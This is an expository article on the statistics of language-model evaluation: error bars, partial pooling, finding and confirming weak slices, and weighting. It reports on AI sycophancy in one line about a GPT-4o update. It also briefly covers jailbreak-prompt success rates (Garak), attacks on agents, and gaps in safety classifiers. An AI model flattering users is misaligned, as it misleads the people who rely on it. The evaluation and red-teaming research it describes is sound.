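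The difference also matters for reading published error bars. For example, Milletarì and Kundu measured a 14.5-point gain in banking support after fine-tuning Qwen-3.8-27b, with a standard error of 1.2 points over 104 tasks. If each version had 20 runs per task, run-to-run noise alone would produce a standard error of about that size, so the reported one probably applies only to these 104 tasks and not to banking support in general. The effect of the training varied a good deal between tasks, with the pass rate rising on 69, falling on 28 and staying the same on 7. A claim about new tasks would need an error bar that includes this variation.

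Even a correct interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the items are like random draws from a larger population, but benchmark builders rarely choose items that way. For Terminal-Bench-Science, the "similar items" are only the tasks its reviewers would have accepted.

### When the usual error bars are too narrow

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, under which an average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few items. GPT-6 Astra's 79.2% on Earth sciences comes from eight tasks with three runs each. If the tasks vary as much as in the worked example, the interval is ±23 points, which puts the upper end at 103%.

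In the position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 items with known true pass rates. At 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they were less reliable on smaller tests. When a model passes every item, the usual interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model can never fail.

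They recommend two alternatives that are nearly as easy to calculate, the Wilson score interval and a simple Bayesian one. For 40 passes out of 50, the usual method gives an interval of 68.9% to 91.1%, and the Wilson method gives 67.0% to 88.8%. The difference is modest here but grows as the slice gets smaller or the pass rate approaches 0 or 100%. Slices this small are common. FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three problems.

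Small slices are especially awkward when a decision depends on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a rule under which a model becomes a concern once it answers 25% of a benchmark correctly, and ask whether 24.9% would be harmless and 25.1% risky. On a 50-item slice, a score of 25% has an interval of about ±12 points, so the test couldn't distinguish a model well below the threshold from one well above it. Luettgau and colleagues suggest basing such decisions on the probability that the true rate exceeds the threshold.

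Error bars also come out too narrow when items are similar, because an evaluator learns little more from five rewordings of a question than from one. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, converted the prompts of well-known benchmarks into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The prompts formed clusters in all 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined. In their experiments, the usual count of independent items was 1.3 to 5.6 times too high. For the 50-item slice with one run per item, an error of that size would widen ±11 points to between ±13 and ±26.

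The method estimated one success rate for each cluster of prompts and averaged the clusters. The experiments used four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security testing tool, on two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. The method predicted held-out results with average errors 4% to 73% lower than those of the usual methods. In one set, attacks appeared to succeed 31% of the time against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. After the correction, the rates were 26% and 24%. When people sorted the prompts into clusters by hand, the order reversed, with 20% for Mamba and 23% for Pythia.

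Part of this change comes from weighting, because a cluster of twenty near-duplicates now counts as much as a single unusual prompt. The corrected interval for Mamba was also narrower than the original (24% to 28%, against 22% to 40%), which is odd because finding fewer independent items should widen it. This is probably because the new interval covers only the clusters in the test. It would need to be wider to cover other kinds of attacks.

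### What retries change

The split of variance between and within items also determines how much a user gains from retrying. The table gives pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) and pass^5 (success in all five) for two slices that both have an 80% pass rate.

| Slice | Pass rate | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item passes 80% of the time | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 80% of items always pass, the rest never do | 80% | 80% | 80% |

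All the variance in the first slice is within items. Retrying nearly always works, but a user who needs five successes in a row will usually be disappointed. All the variance in the second slice is between items, so retrying is pointless. For two attempts there are exact formulas, where μ is the average pass rate:

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − μ)² − τ²

pass^2 = μ² + τ²

Variance between items lowers pass@2 and raises pass^2 by the same amount. For the slice with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, pass@2 is 87% and pass^2 is 73%.

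NIST gives a real pair of this kind from the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin task, the models' results were more consistent on any given question but varied more from question to question. Retrying should therefore help more on "Formal Fallacies", and a single success there is a weaker sign that the next attempt will succeed.

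Raising the observed pass rate to the kth power overestimates pass^k on average when the number of runs is limited, because it in effect counts one lucky run several times. If a model passes an item on 8 of 10 runs, this method estimates pass^5 as 0.8⁵, or 33%. Milletarì and Kundu instead use an unbiased estimate, the share of all possible groups of five runs that contain only passes. There are 252 ways to choose five runs from ten and 56 ways to choose five from the eight passes, so the estimate is 56/252, or 22%.

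Pass@k for large k is harder still to estimate. If a model fails an item on all ten runs, its chance of success might be zero, or it might be 1%, which would give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) uses the pattern of success rates across all tasks to estimate a whole benchmark's pass@k curve from few runs. In tests on three coding benchmarks, allowing for a group of tasks with no chance of success was particularly informative where many success rates were close to zero.

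### Borrowing strength from other slices

When a slice is tiny and no more items are available, an evaluator can use its raw score, which is noisy, or assume that the slice is like the rest, which may be false. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that moves the estimate from the raw score towards what the other slices predict, and moves it further when the raw score is noisier. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, describes the trade-off in general terms, with too much pooling biasing the estimates and too little leaving them unstable.

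Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use this formula:

estimate = b × prediction + (1 − b) × raw score, with b = σ² / (σ² + A)

Here σ² is the variance of the raw score due to chance, and A measures how far the slices' true pass rates tend to lie from their predictions. In the simplest version, the prediction for every slice is the overall average. Suppose this average is 80%, the true rates of the slices have a standard deviation of 10 points around it (A = 0.01), and the model has scored 50% on questions about drug doses. The pooled estimate then depends on the number of dose questions:

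| Dose questions | Raw score | b | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.71 | 71% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.33 | 60% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.05 | 51% |

To test their method, Fogliato and colleagues drew small samples from large benchmarks 1,000 times and treated the score on the full benchmark as the truth. Their predictions came from a regression model that used features such as the topic's text and the language model's confidence. In multiple-choice tests, pooled estimates had an average squared error about 30% lower than raw scores and 20% lower than the regression predictions alone, and their intervals were about 20% narrower. On BIG-bench's text-generation tasks, raw scores were more accurate. Most BIG-bench slices are large, so there was little noise to remove.

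Researchers have since built this idea into *hierarchical models*, which estimate items, slices and overall ability together. The HiBayES team applied one to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, close to the raw scores because both groups were large. The overall figure changed much more, from a plain average of about 78% over all questions to roughly two-thirds, midway between the two domains. That change comes mainly from counting the domains equally, which an evaluator could do without a hierarchical model.

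The team also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Conventional tests had shown significant differences on two of them. The hierarchical model showed differences on the same two, and showed more clearly that one gap was larger than the other. On GAIA, the hierarchical model was mainly useful for separating the effect of reasoning effort from that of task difficulty. More effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level, but helped o1 only on the easy and medium tasks.

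Keller and colleagues mostly gained precision from their statistical models, which estimate an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the plain averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies between questions. The fitted difficulties can also help check a benchmark, and on GPQA-Diamond they bore little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels.

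### The danger for a truly bad slice

If the model's true accuracy on dose questions is 50%, the pooled estimate of 60% from 50 questions makes a 30-point shortfall look like 20 points, and the estimate of 71% from ten questions makes it look like 9. Pooling lowers the average error across all slices, but it can still increase the error for the slice that matters most.

Medical statisticians have studied this problem because a drug may fail in one group of patients and work in the others. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulates a trial in which a drug does nothing for one subgroup. On the trial's scale, 0 means no effect and negative numbers mean a benefit.

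| Method | Average error in the subgroup where the drug fails | 95% intervals containing the truth | Subgroup correctly ranked worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 0.00 | 95% | 51% |
| Partial pooling | −0.09 | 93% | 63% |
| Overall average for everyone | −0.39 | 15% | n/a |

Applying the overall average to everyone makes the drug look effective in the subgroup where it is useless. Partial pooling makes it look slightly effective there, but identifies that subgroup more reliably than raw estimates do. Raw estimates for small subgroups vary so much that, nearly half the time, some other subgroup looks worst by chance. The raw estimate for whichever subgroup looks worst is also too pessimistic by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.11 under partial pooling. These results come from one simulated scenario with one clear outlier, and the methods could compare differently under another pattern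 of effects.

An evaluator can also limit which slices share information. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shares information between subdomains of the same field but treats fields such as coding and law as independent, on the grounds that they require different skills. A good coding score therefore cannot raise the estimate for law. The assumption of independence is debatable, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, and it makes the estimates somewhat less precise. That loss of precision seems acceptable for a slice where errors are dangerous.

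For the hospital, pooled estimates are a good way to decide which slices to investigate first, but a poor substitute for the raw score and its interval when judging whether the model is safe on doses. Testing the model on more dose questions is a better remedy than pooling. With 225 dose questions and a raw score of 50%, b falls to 0.1 and the pooled estimate is 53%, so it hardly matters which method the hospital uses.

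## How are weak slices found, and how are chance findings weeded out?

The hospital tested its models on drug doses because somebody there knew that dose errors are dangerous. But often nobody knows in advance where a model is weak, so the evaluator must search a few thousand scored items for groups that the model fails unusually often. The methods differ mainly in whether a person, a search through labelled attributes, a clustering algorithm or a language model proposes the groups.

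### Searching through labels

Evaluators can choose the slices before seeing any results, using labels the items already have, such as language or topic. *Gender Shades* did this. Such slices have clear meanings, and keeping the list short limits false alarms. But the right labels must have been recorded, and Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that a developer can collect them only by anticipating the kinds of error that matter.

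Language models have made labelling much less work. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes SemSlicer, a tool in which a user writes a criterion in plain words and a language model marks every item that meets it. The hospital could use it to find all questions about children, even if no one had recorded the patients' ages, but it would still have to think of checking that group.

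A computer can go further and try every combination of labels. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, start with all slices defined by one attribute, then combine them into pairs, then triples, and so on. One of the pairs in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), for example, consists of pictures of men who are more than 90% hidden behind something. SliceLine ignores any slice with fewer than 32 items or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. A slice can't have more items or more errors than the broader slices that contain it, so once a slice is too small or its best possible score is too low, the program can skip everything inside it. This makes an exact search feasible, and it returns the K slices with the highest scores on this formula:

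score = α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all items / items in slice − 1)

The first part of SliceLine's score rewards a high error rate and the second penalizes small slices, with α setting the balance. SliceLine reports only slices that score above zero. At α = 0.5, the value in the published listing of the algorithm, a slice smaller than the whole test would need more errors than the whole test contains to score above zero, so in practice α has to be closer to 1.

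The hospital's model A got 95 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 50 of the 100 dose questions. At α = 0.95, the dose slice scores 3.6, so SliceLine could report it. A slice of 32 questions would need at least 8 errors to be reported. At this setting, a slice must contain more than 5.3% of all the model's errors, however high its own error rate. SliceLine counts every mistake the same, so if ten of a model's 1,000 mistakes are lethal, it will not report those ten as a slice, because they are only 1% of the errors.

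### Clustering the errors

Searching combinations of labels doesn't help when the items have no useful labels, which is common with images and free text. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays learned to look for chest drains, the tubes doctors insert as treatment, because many of the X-rays in their training data showed one. The models often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may not have been treated yet. Hospital records may not say which X-rays show a drain, so a search based on those records could miss this weakness.

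Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, tackle this in three steps. They first convert each image into an embedding, using a model that places images and texts in the same space. They then fit a mixture model, which assumes that the items come from a number of overlapping groups. The weight of item i in group j is proportional to

P(group j) × P(embedding of i | group j) × [P(true label of i | group j) × P(prediction for i | group j)]^γ

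With γ = 0, Domino groups examples by resemblance alone. A larger γ favours groups whose members share a kind of error, such as a true label of "collapsed lung" and a prediction of "normal". Finally, Domino compares the centre of each group with thousands of phrases in the same space and returns the closest one as a description.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases from photographs, X-rays and brain recordings, each with a known weak slice. Domino found 36% of these slices, while no earlier method found more than 23%. On photographs, its top phrase named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool can create a false sense of security, which is a reasonable worry because Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the known weak slices.

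Domino's descriptions come from a separate model, so they may not reflect why the tested model fails. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, avoid this by working with concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first predict concepts that people can read, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use only those concepts to predict a label, such as melanoma. A researcher can overwrite one concept and see how the label changes. CB-SLICE uses this in three steps:

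1. Find the concepts that, when overwritten, most change the predictions on misclassified items.
2. Cluster the misclassified items by the model's confidence in those concepts, so that items with the same concept errors end up together.
3. Describe each cluster by the concepts that, when overwritten, most change which items belong to it.

Konforti and colleagues compared it with Domino and three other methods on four image benchmarks, each with two known failures. GEORGE clusters the classifier's internal representations, Spotlight looks for dense regions of high error, and *HiBug2* (2025) enumerates combinations of descriptive tags. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the best-matching slice's ten most typical members that belong to the known failure, and the second is the same share among all members of the slice.

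| Benchmark and known failures | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| CelebA: blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.00 / 0.09 |
| MetaShift: cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
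| MNIST-Sum: two uncommon kinds of digit pair | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

These results are for one way of training the classifier, and a second way gave similar results. CB-SLICE had an advantage because its list of concepts included the attributes that define the known failures, such as a bird's background. CB-SLICE also found a failure that nobody had planted, in which the classifier read a right-hand 3 as a 2 and gave a sum of 5 instead of 6. The method depends on good concept labels and on training a concept bottleneck model, so it can't be applied directly to a chatbot.

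### Asking language models to name the weaknesses

For chatbots and agents, researchers now often have a language model read the failures and describe them. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) applies this to teams of AI agents. A model describes what went wrong in each failed run, without seeing a list of possible failures. An algorithm clusters the descriptions, and the model names each cluster. The researchers banned vague words such as "verification" and "communicate" from the names, so the model had to use more specific ones such as "moved without confirming layout". The process produced sixteen failure themes.

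A pattern that is common in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones, in which case it does not explain the failures. *PARLEY* (2026), a study of agents that solve puzzles together, guards against this by extracting errors from all 400 conversations, including the successful ones. In *The Collaboration Tax*, a separate model judged every run without seeing the clusters, and the researchers checked its judgments against those of three experts.

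A language-model judge can be badly wrong. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) analysed 630 records of attacks on agents and found that the success rate according to such a judge differed from the rate in actual execution by 73 to 100 percentage points. Slices built on the judge's verdicts would mostly reflect its errors. *FailureScope* instead clusters items by which of 18 models pass or fail them, regardless of what the failures look like. This can show that some questions need a common skill, but items that every model fails all have the same pattern, so the method can't separate one shared weakness from another.

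The methods above all use existing results, but *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write new questions. Some explore topics that the search has neglected, and others vary a question that the tested model got wrong. The system chooses which earlier question to build on by adding each question's failure rate so far to a bonus for questions it has seldom tried. It uses only questions with checkable answers, and the model that writes them can search the web and run code to verify the answers.

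ProbeLLM then clusters the failures and asks a language model to name each cluster. It shows the language model a few typical failures and some borderline ones, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. The pairs show where the weakness stops. Without them, a model that fails only on sums with negative numbers might get the label "fails at arithmetic".

When the search started from MMLU questions, Grok-4.1-fast failed 47% of the resulting questions and Llama-3.1-8B failed 86%. These rates don't estimate how often the models fail on MMLU or in use, because the search deliberately targeted areas where failures were common. They also have no weights, so they can't be used in the identity that links slices to an overall rate.

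Developers can also sort real user conversations, which helps when they don't know what people are asking. Anthropic's system, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), uses a model to summarize each conversation, clusters the summaries, and names the clusters. It then groups thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad topics. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

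Scoring the clusters shows which ones are weak slices. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged the conversations in each cluster with a separate model's ratings of how worrying those conversations were. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Because the comparison treats the second model's ratings as the truth, it can identify clusters to investigate but can't establish whether the classifiers or the second model was right.

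Privacy protections can hide small groups. Clio normally discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, although Anthropic lifts this rule for safety investigations. *Urania* (2025), which similarly groups about 4,000 summaries into about 70 topics, uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single person's data can noticeably change the result. A topic that only one person raises therefore can't appear. Even without these protections, Tamkin and colleagues say, Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

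### Two hundred sound slices

However the slices are chosen, a long enough list will contain some that look bad by luck. Suppose a model is equally good on 200 slices, and an evaluator tests each for weakness at the usual 5% level, so that a slice with no real weakness fails one time in twenty. About ten slices will look weak, and the chance that none does is practically zero if the tests are independent. Just twelve yes/no attributes give 288 slices, 24 with one condition and 264 with two, and about 14 of these would look weak by chance.

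*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), the paper on SliceLine's predecessor Slice Finder, warned of this problem, and Slice Finder included a statistical control for it. Sagadeeva and Boehm preferred a simpler score. They argued that false discoveries were unlikely when a program returns only a few slices, requires each to be large, and leaves a person to inspect them. Returning only a few slices doesn't help much, because the worst few out of thousands are the ones most likely to be there by luck. Inspection doesn't help much either if the inspector sees the same errors that put the slice on the list.

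Partial pooling makes the error rate of the worst-looking slice less exaggerated, but an evaluator still has to decide which slices to report.

The standard way to weed out chance findings is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each slice, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model is no weaker on that slice, and ranks the slices from the smallest p-value up. To limit the expected share of false findings to 10% among 200 slices, the evaluator finds the last rank r at which the p-value is no more than 0.10 × r/200, and reports every slice up to that rank. If only one slice passes, its p-value must be at most 0.0005, which is one hundredth of the 5% level.

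### Using fake slices to set the bar

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, set the bar with decoys, which are fake slices that have no connection to the errors. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and then works as follows:

1. Split the items into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, measure the gap in the discovery set between the error rates of items with and without it.
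3. Create decoys by taking a property at random and shuffling its yes/no labels among the items. A decoy has as many members as the real slice, but any gap it shows is due to chance.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false findings is 10% or less, and keep the properties whose gaps reach it.
5. Measure the survivors again in the holdout set. Report a property only if the gap has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

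The estimate in step 4 is

(real slices / decoys) × (decoys above the threshold / real slices above the threshold).

For example, with 10 properties and 200 decoys, a threshold that 6 properties reach is acceptable if at most 12 decoys reach it, since 10/200 × 12/6 = 0.1.

Repantis and colleagues ran three audits of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In the controlled audit, the model had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup, from project to code, and others needed three, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The other two audits used samples of MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the shorter documents in LongBench v2. The last column gives the error rates of slices that SliceLine found in the same results.

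| Audit | Questions | Overall error rate | Properties tested | Confirmed by JANUS | SliceLine's slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 160 | 36% | 10 | 6 | 88–95% |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 44% | 7 | 0 | 55–57% |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 51% | 41 | 0 | 85–93% |

In the controlled audit, the model got 65% of long-chain questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. It sometimes stopped early and gave the vendor's key instead of the code. Five of the six confirmed properties involved long chains, so they are probably one weakness counted five times. The sixth was a strength, as the model made fewer errors when the relevant rows came late in the tables (22.5% compared with 50%).

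The worst slice SliceLine found in LongBench v2 had an error rate of 93%. Its questions had shorter documents, a high overlap in wording between question and document, and few names. None of these properties passed JANUS's discovery step, though it would be easy to invent an explanation for the slice. The two methods searched different sets of slices, so JANUS didn't directly test this combination.

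In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a gap of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Only one, a high density of names, had a larger gap than 95% of the decoys. Its gap was 36 points in the discovery set but 5 points in the holdout set, which was too small to report. Luck had probably inflated the discovery gap, although the holdout result doesn't prove that the true gap is zero.

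The decoys added little. With the same holdout check, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six properties in the controlled audit and none in the others. It also raised fewer false alarms when Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any remaining pattern was due to chance. JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 3.3% of the shuffled controlled audits, 2.6% of the MuSiQue ones and 8.5% of the LongBench ones, compared with 1.4%, 1.6% and 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

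LongBench did worst because JANUS compared 41 properties with only 100 decoys. A property passes the discovery step if its gap is larger than every decoy's. If all 41 properties are sound, one of them will have the largest of the 141 gaps about 29% of the time (41/141). Repantis and colleagues measured 23%. The holdout check removed most of these false alarms, and in a second run of the test, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut the rate of confirmed false alarms from 8.4% to 3.7%.

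A result of "0 of 41" is also little evidence that a model has no weak slices. In simulations with one truly weak slice covering half the items, JANUS confirmed a 15-point weakness in fewer than 10% of audits of these sizes. For JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time, the weakness had to be 36 or 37 points in the controlled and MuSiQue set-ups, and 46 or 47 points in the LongBench one.

Confirming a weak slice takes many more questions when the slice is smaller. If a model gets 20% of the questions in a slice wrong and 5% of the rest, the holdout set needs about 470 questions to give the slice an 80% chance of passing the holdout check when it makes up a tenth of the test, and about 4,500 when it makes up a hundredth, by Repantis and colleagues' planning formula. The discovery set needs its own questions in addition to these.

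The same precaution applies to weaknesses that a language model suggests after reading the errors. Testing a suggestion on those same errors will nearly always make it look right. Repantis and colleagues therefore require that any errors used to propose a property come from items outside both the discovery and holdout sets.

### Whether discovered slices are real

A slice can be misleading even when its error rate isn't due to chance. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A discovery method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%. The user sees only misclassified pictures of zebras with people and concludes that the classifier always fails on such pictures.

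To measure how often methods find real weaknesses, Plumb and colleagues planted one to three weaknesses in each classifier by mislabelling certain kinds of picture in its training data. They used artificial images of simple coloured shapes first, then photographs. A method got credit for a weakness only if its slices were pure enough and covered enough of it, with a threshold of 80% for the artificial images and 50% for the photographs.

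| Method | Weaknesses found, artificial images | Weaknesses found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Plumb and colleagues' own method, PlaneSpot, clusters a two-dimensional map of the classifier's representations. All the methods did much worse on photographs, despite the easier standard. When a classifier had several weaknesses, the methods found a smaller share of them, partly because they merged different ones into a single slice. On photographs, they were all worse at finding narrow weaknesses, such as elephants with people, than broad ones, such as zebras. Only 2% to 9% of the slices they returned for the artificial images were false. The researchers could not calculate this rate for photographs, because a classifier trained on real pictures may have weaknesses that nobody planted.

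Finding a slice is useful only if people understand it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed slices of photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where the model failed. The students gave descriptions such as "broccoli on pizza", and the researchers collected new photographs to match each one. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the new photographs was more than 20 points below its accuracy on all pictures of that object.

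Students were right 35% of the time when they saw a random selection of the model's errors, 49% with PlaneSpot's slices, and 73% with Domino's. Only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant. These rates cover 136 of the 180 descriptions, because Johnson and colleagues could not find enough matching photographs for the rest. The excluded descriptions probably include many rare kinds of picture, so the study is least informative about the narrow slices that are hardest to find.

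The students' confidence would have been a poor guide to whether their descriptions were correct. Slices from Domino and PlaneSpot were easier to describe than random errors, and more of their pictures fitted the description. But when at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a slice fitted, the description was correct only 60% of the time, about the same as for all slices from the two methods (61%). The three students who saw each slice all gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices. They were looking at everyday photographs, and doctors might do better with X-rays. Even when a description fits a slice well, the model still needs to be tested on new items that match it.

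### What no search can find

No method can find a slice that is missing from the data. If the hospital's test contains no handwritten prescriptions, SliceLine has none to count, Domino has none to cluster, and JANUS cannot test handwriting as a property. Even if the test included them, JANUS could confirm a weakness on them only if somebody had proposed handwriting as a property.

The failure also needs a score, and OpenAI's release tests for the sycophantic GPT-4o update had none for sycophancy.

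ProbeLLM can write inputs that the original benchmark lacks, but only ones that its question writer generates and whose answers it can check. Real conversations can contain inputs that no tester would think of. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues caution that Clio can't prove that a harmful pattern is absent, since its summaries or clusters may miss the pattern and users may disguise what they are doing. The hospital also has no conversations of its own to search until its staff start using the model.

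## How should the parts be weighted when they are added up?

Model B overtakes model A once more than 10.7% of the questions are about doses. The share in the hospital's test was 10%, but that came from the number of dose questions somebody had written, and nobody there had decided that doses deserved that weight.

Every average has weights like these, even if no one chose them. The table shows six ways of adding up the same slice results, assuming that 2% of real questions will be about doses. In the fourth row, each dose error counts as ten routine errors.

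| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question counts equally | 90.5% | 90.3% | A |
| Both slices count equally | 72.5% | 83.5% | B |
| Slices count by expected use | 94.1% | 91.7% | A |
| Expected use, dose errors count tenfold (penalty per 1,000 questions) | 149 | 128 | B |
| Worst slice only | 50% | 75% | B |
| At least 70% in every slice | fails | passes | B |

### Counting every question or every benchmark equally

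A plain average over questions gives the share of the test that the model passed, and it requires only the scores. The topics with the most questions dominate the average, and they often have the most questions because those were easy to collect.

On LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the weights depend on who visits. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 of the site's 2025 votes by topic. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and software. Over 1,000 were simple greetings, and voters picked a winner in 79% of those cases even though the replies often hardly differed. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times.

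Counting each benchmark equally stops a large test from dominating the small ones, but it gives individual questions very unequal weights. In its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives 15% to the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science and 5% to the 657 tasks of AutomationBench, so one science task counts as much as 28 office-automation tasks. The smallest test also contributes the most noise. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines a leaderboard that averaged six benchmarks equally. That average behaved statistically much like the smallest benchmark, GSM8K, whereas pooling all the questions gave results typical of the largest, MMLU.

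Even an unweighted mean gives more weight to whatever is divided into more parts. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of agents that use financial tools, averages nine measures. A language model judges six of them and the other three are computed, so the model's judgments carry 67% of the weight. This imbalance had little effect on the ranking of 13 models, which had a correlation of 0.974 with the ranking obtained by giving the judged and computed measures half the weight each.

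### Weighting by how often people ask

To learn how often a model will fail its staff, the hospital should weight each slice by its share of their questions. It can do this without new tests by multiplying each question's score by

share of this kind of question in use / share of this kind in the test.

If 2% of real questions are about doses, each dose question counts 0.2 and each routine question counts 1.09.

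*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) gives a formal version of this method, with demanding assumptions. The evaluator must know how often each kind of question comes up in use. The model must do equally well on each kind in the test and in use. The test must also include every kind of question that people ask, because weighting cannot make up for a missing kind.

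Unequal weights also make the overall score less precise. If the weights add up to 1, the test is about as precise as one with 1/Σw² equally weighted questions, where w is the weight of each question. If half of the hospital's questions were about doses, its 1,000-question test would be about as precise as one with 360 equally weighted questions.

*PowerBench* (2026), which measures bias in how 24 models respond to requests that would shift power, has the same problem with models instead of questions. Its usage-weighted results count each model by its share of real requests. The effective number of models is 5.3 with gpt-5.6-luna included and 12.4 without it, which implies that this model received about 40% of the requests. The researchers kept it in their main results because the imbalance was real in the period they studied, but the results may not hold once people switch to another model.

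Usage weights can also correct a bias towards the areas a model knows well. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains this with a bridge. Each pylon is a task the model has mastered, and between pylons the model has to guess. The spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But the 8-metre spans make up 80% of the distance a person walks, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres would wrongly conclude from the 5-metre average that the bridge is safe.

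In the full model, the pylons stand at random points. The span a user lands in is then, on average, twice as long as the average span. This also doubles the expected squared error, because the error within a span grows in proportion to its length. Doubling the number of pylons in the example shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the user still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones, so the model improves but stays just as uneven. Gans argues that showing users where the pylons are can therefore make a tool worth using even when it is too unreliable to use without that information.

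This is a theoretical model, and its result depends on what the benchmark averages over. A benchmark that sampled tasks as users meet them would report 6.8 metres. Gans also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly and that the pylons are placed at random. Developers train heavily on common requests, which puts pylons where most people walk and could shrink or reverse the effect.

*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) compares SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding benchmark, with 4,782 sessions in which software engineers worked with an agent in JetBrains programming tools. New features and bug fixes account for 93.8% of the benchmark's tasks but well under half of the engineers' messages. The engineers also asked for explanations, plans and code reviews, and often switched between kinds of request within a session.

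Reweighting SWE-Bench Pro could not fix this, since the benchmark has hardly any tasks of the missing kinds. Slinko and colleagues instead split each task description into three successive messages and added questions about the code with answers that a program could check. They then selected the combinations that best matched real sessions in the number of messages, the kinds of request, and the order in which one kind follows another. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, splitting alone scored 59.6 and the selected combinations scored 77.8.

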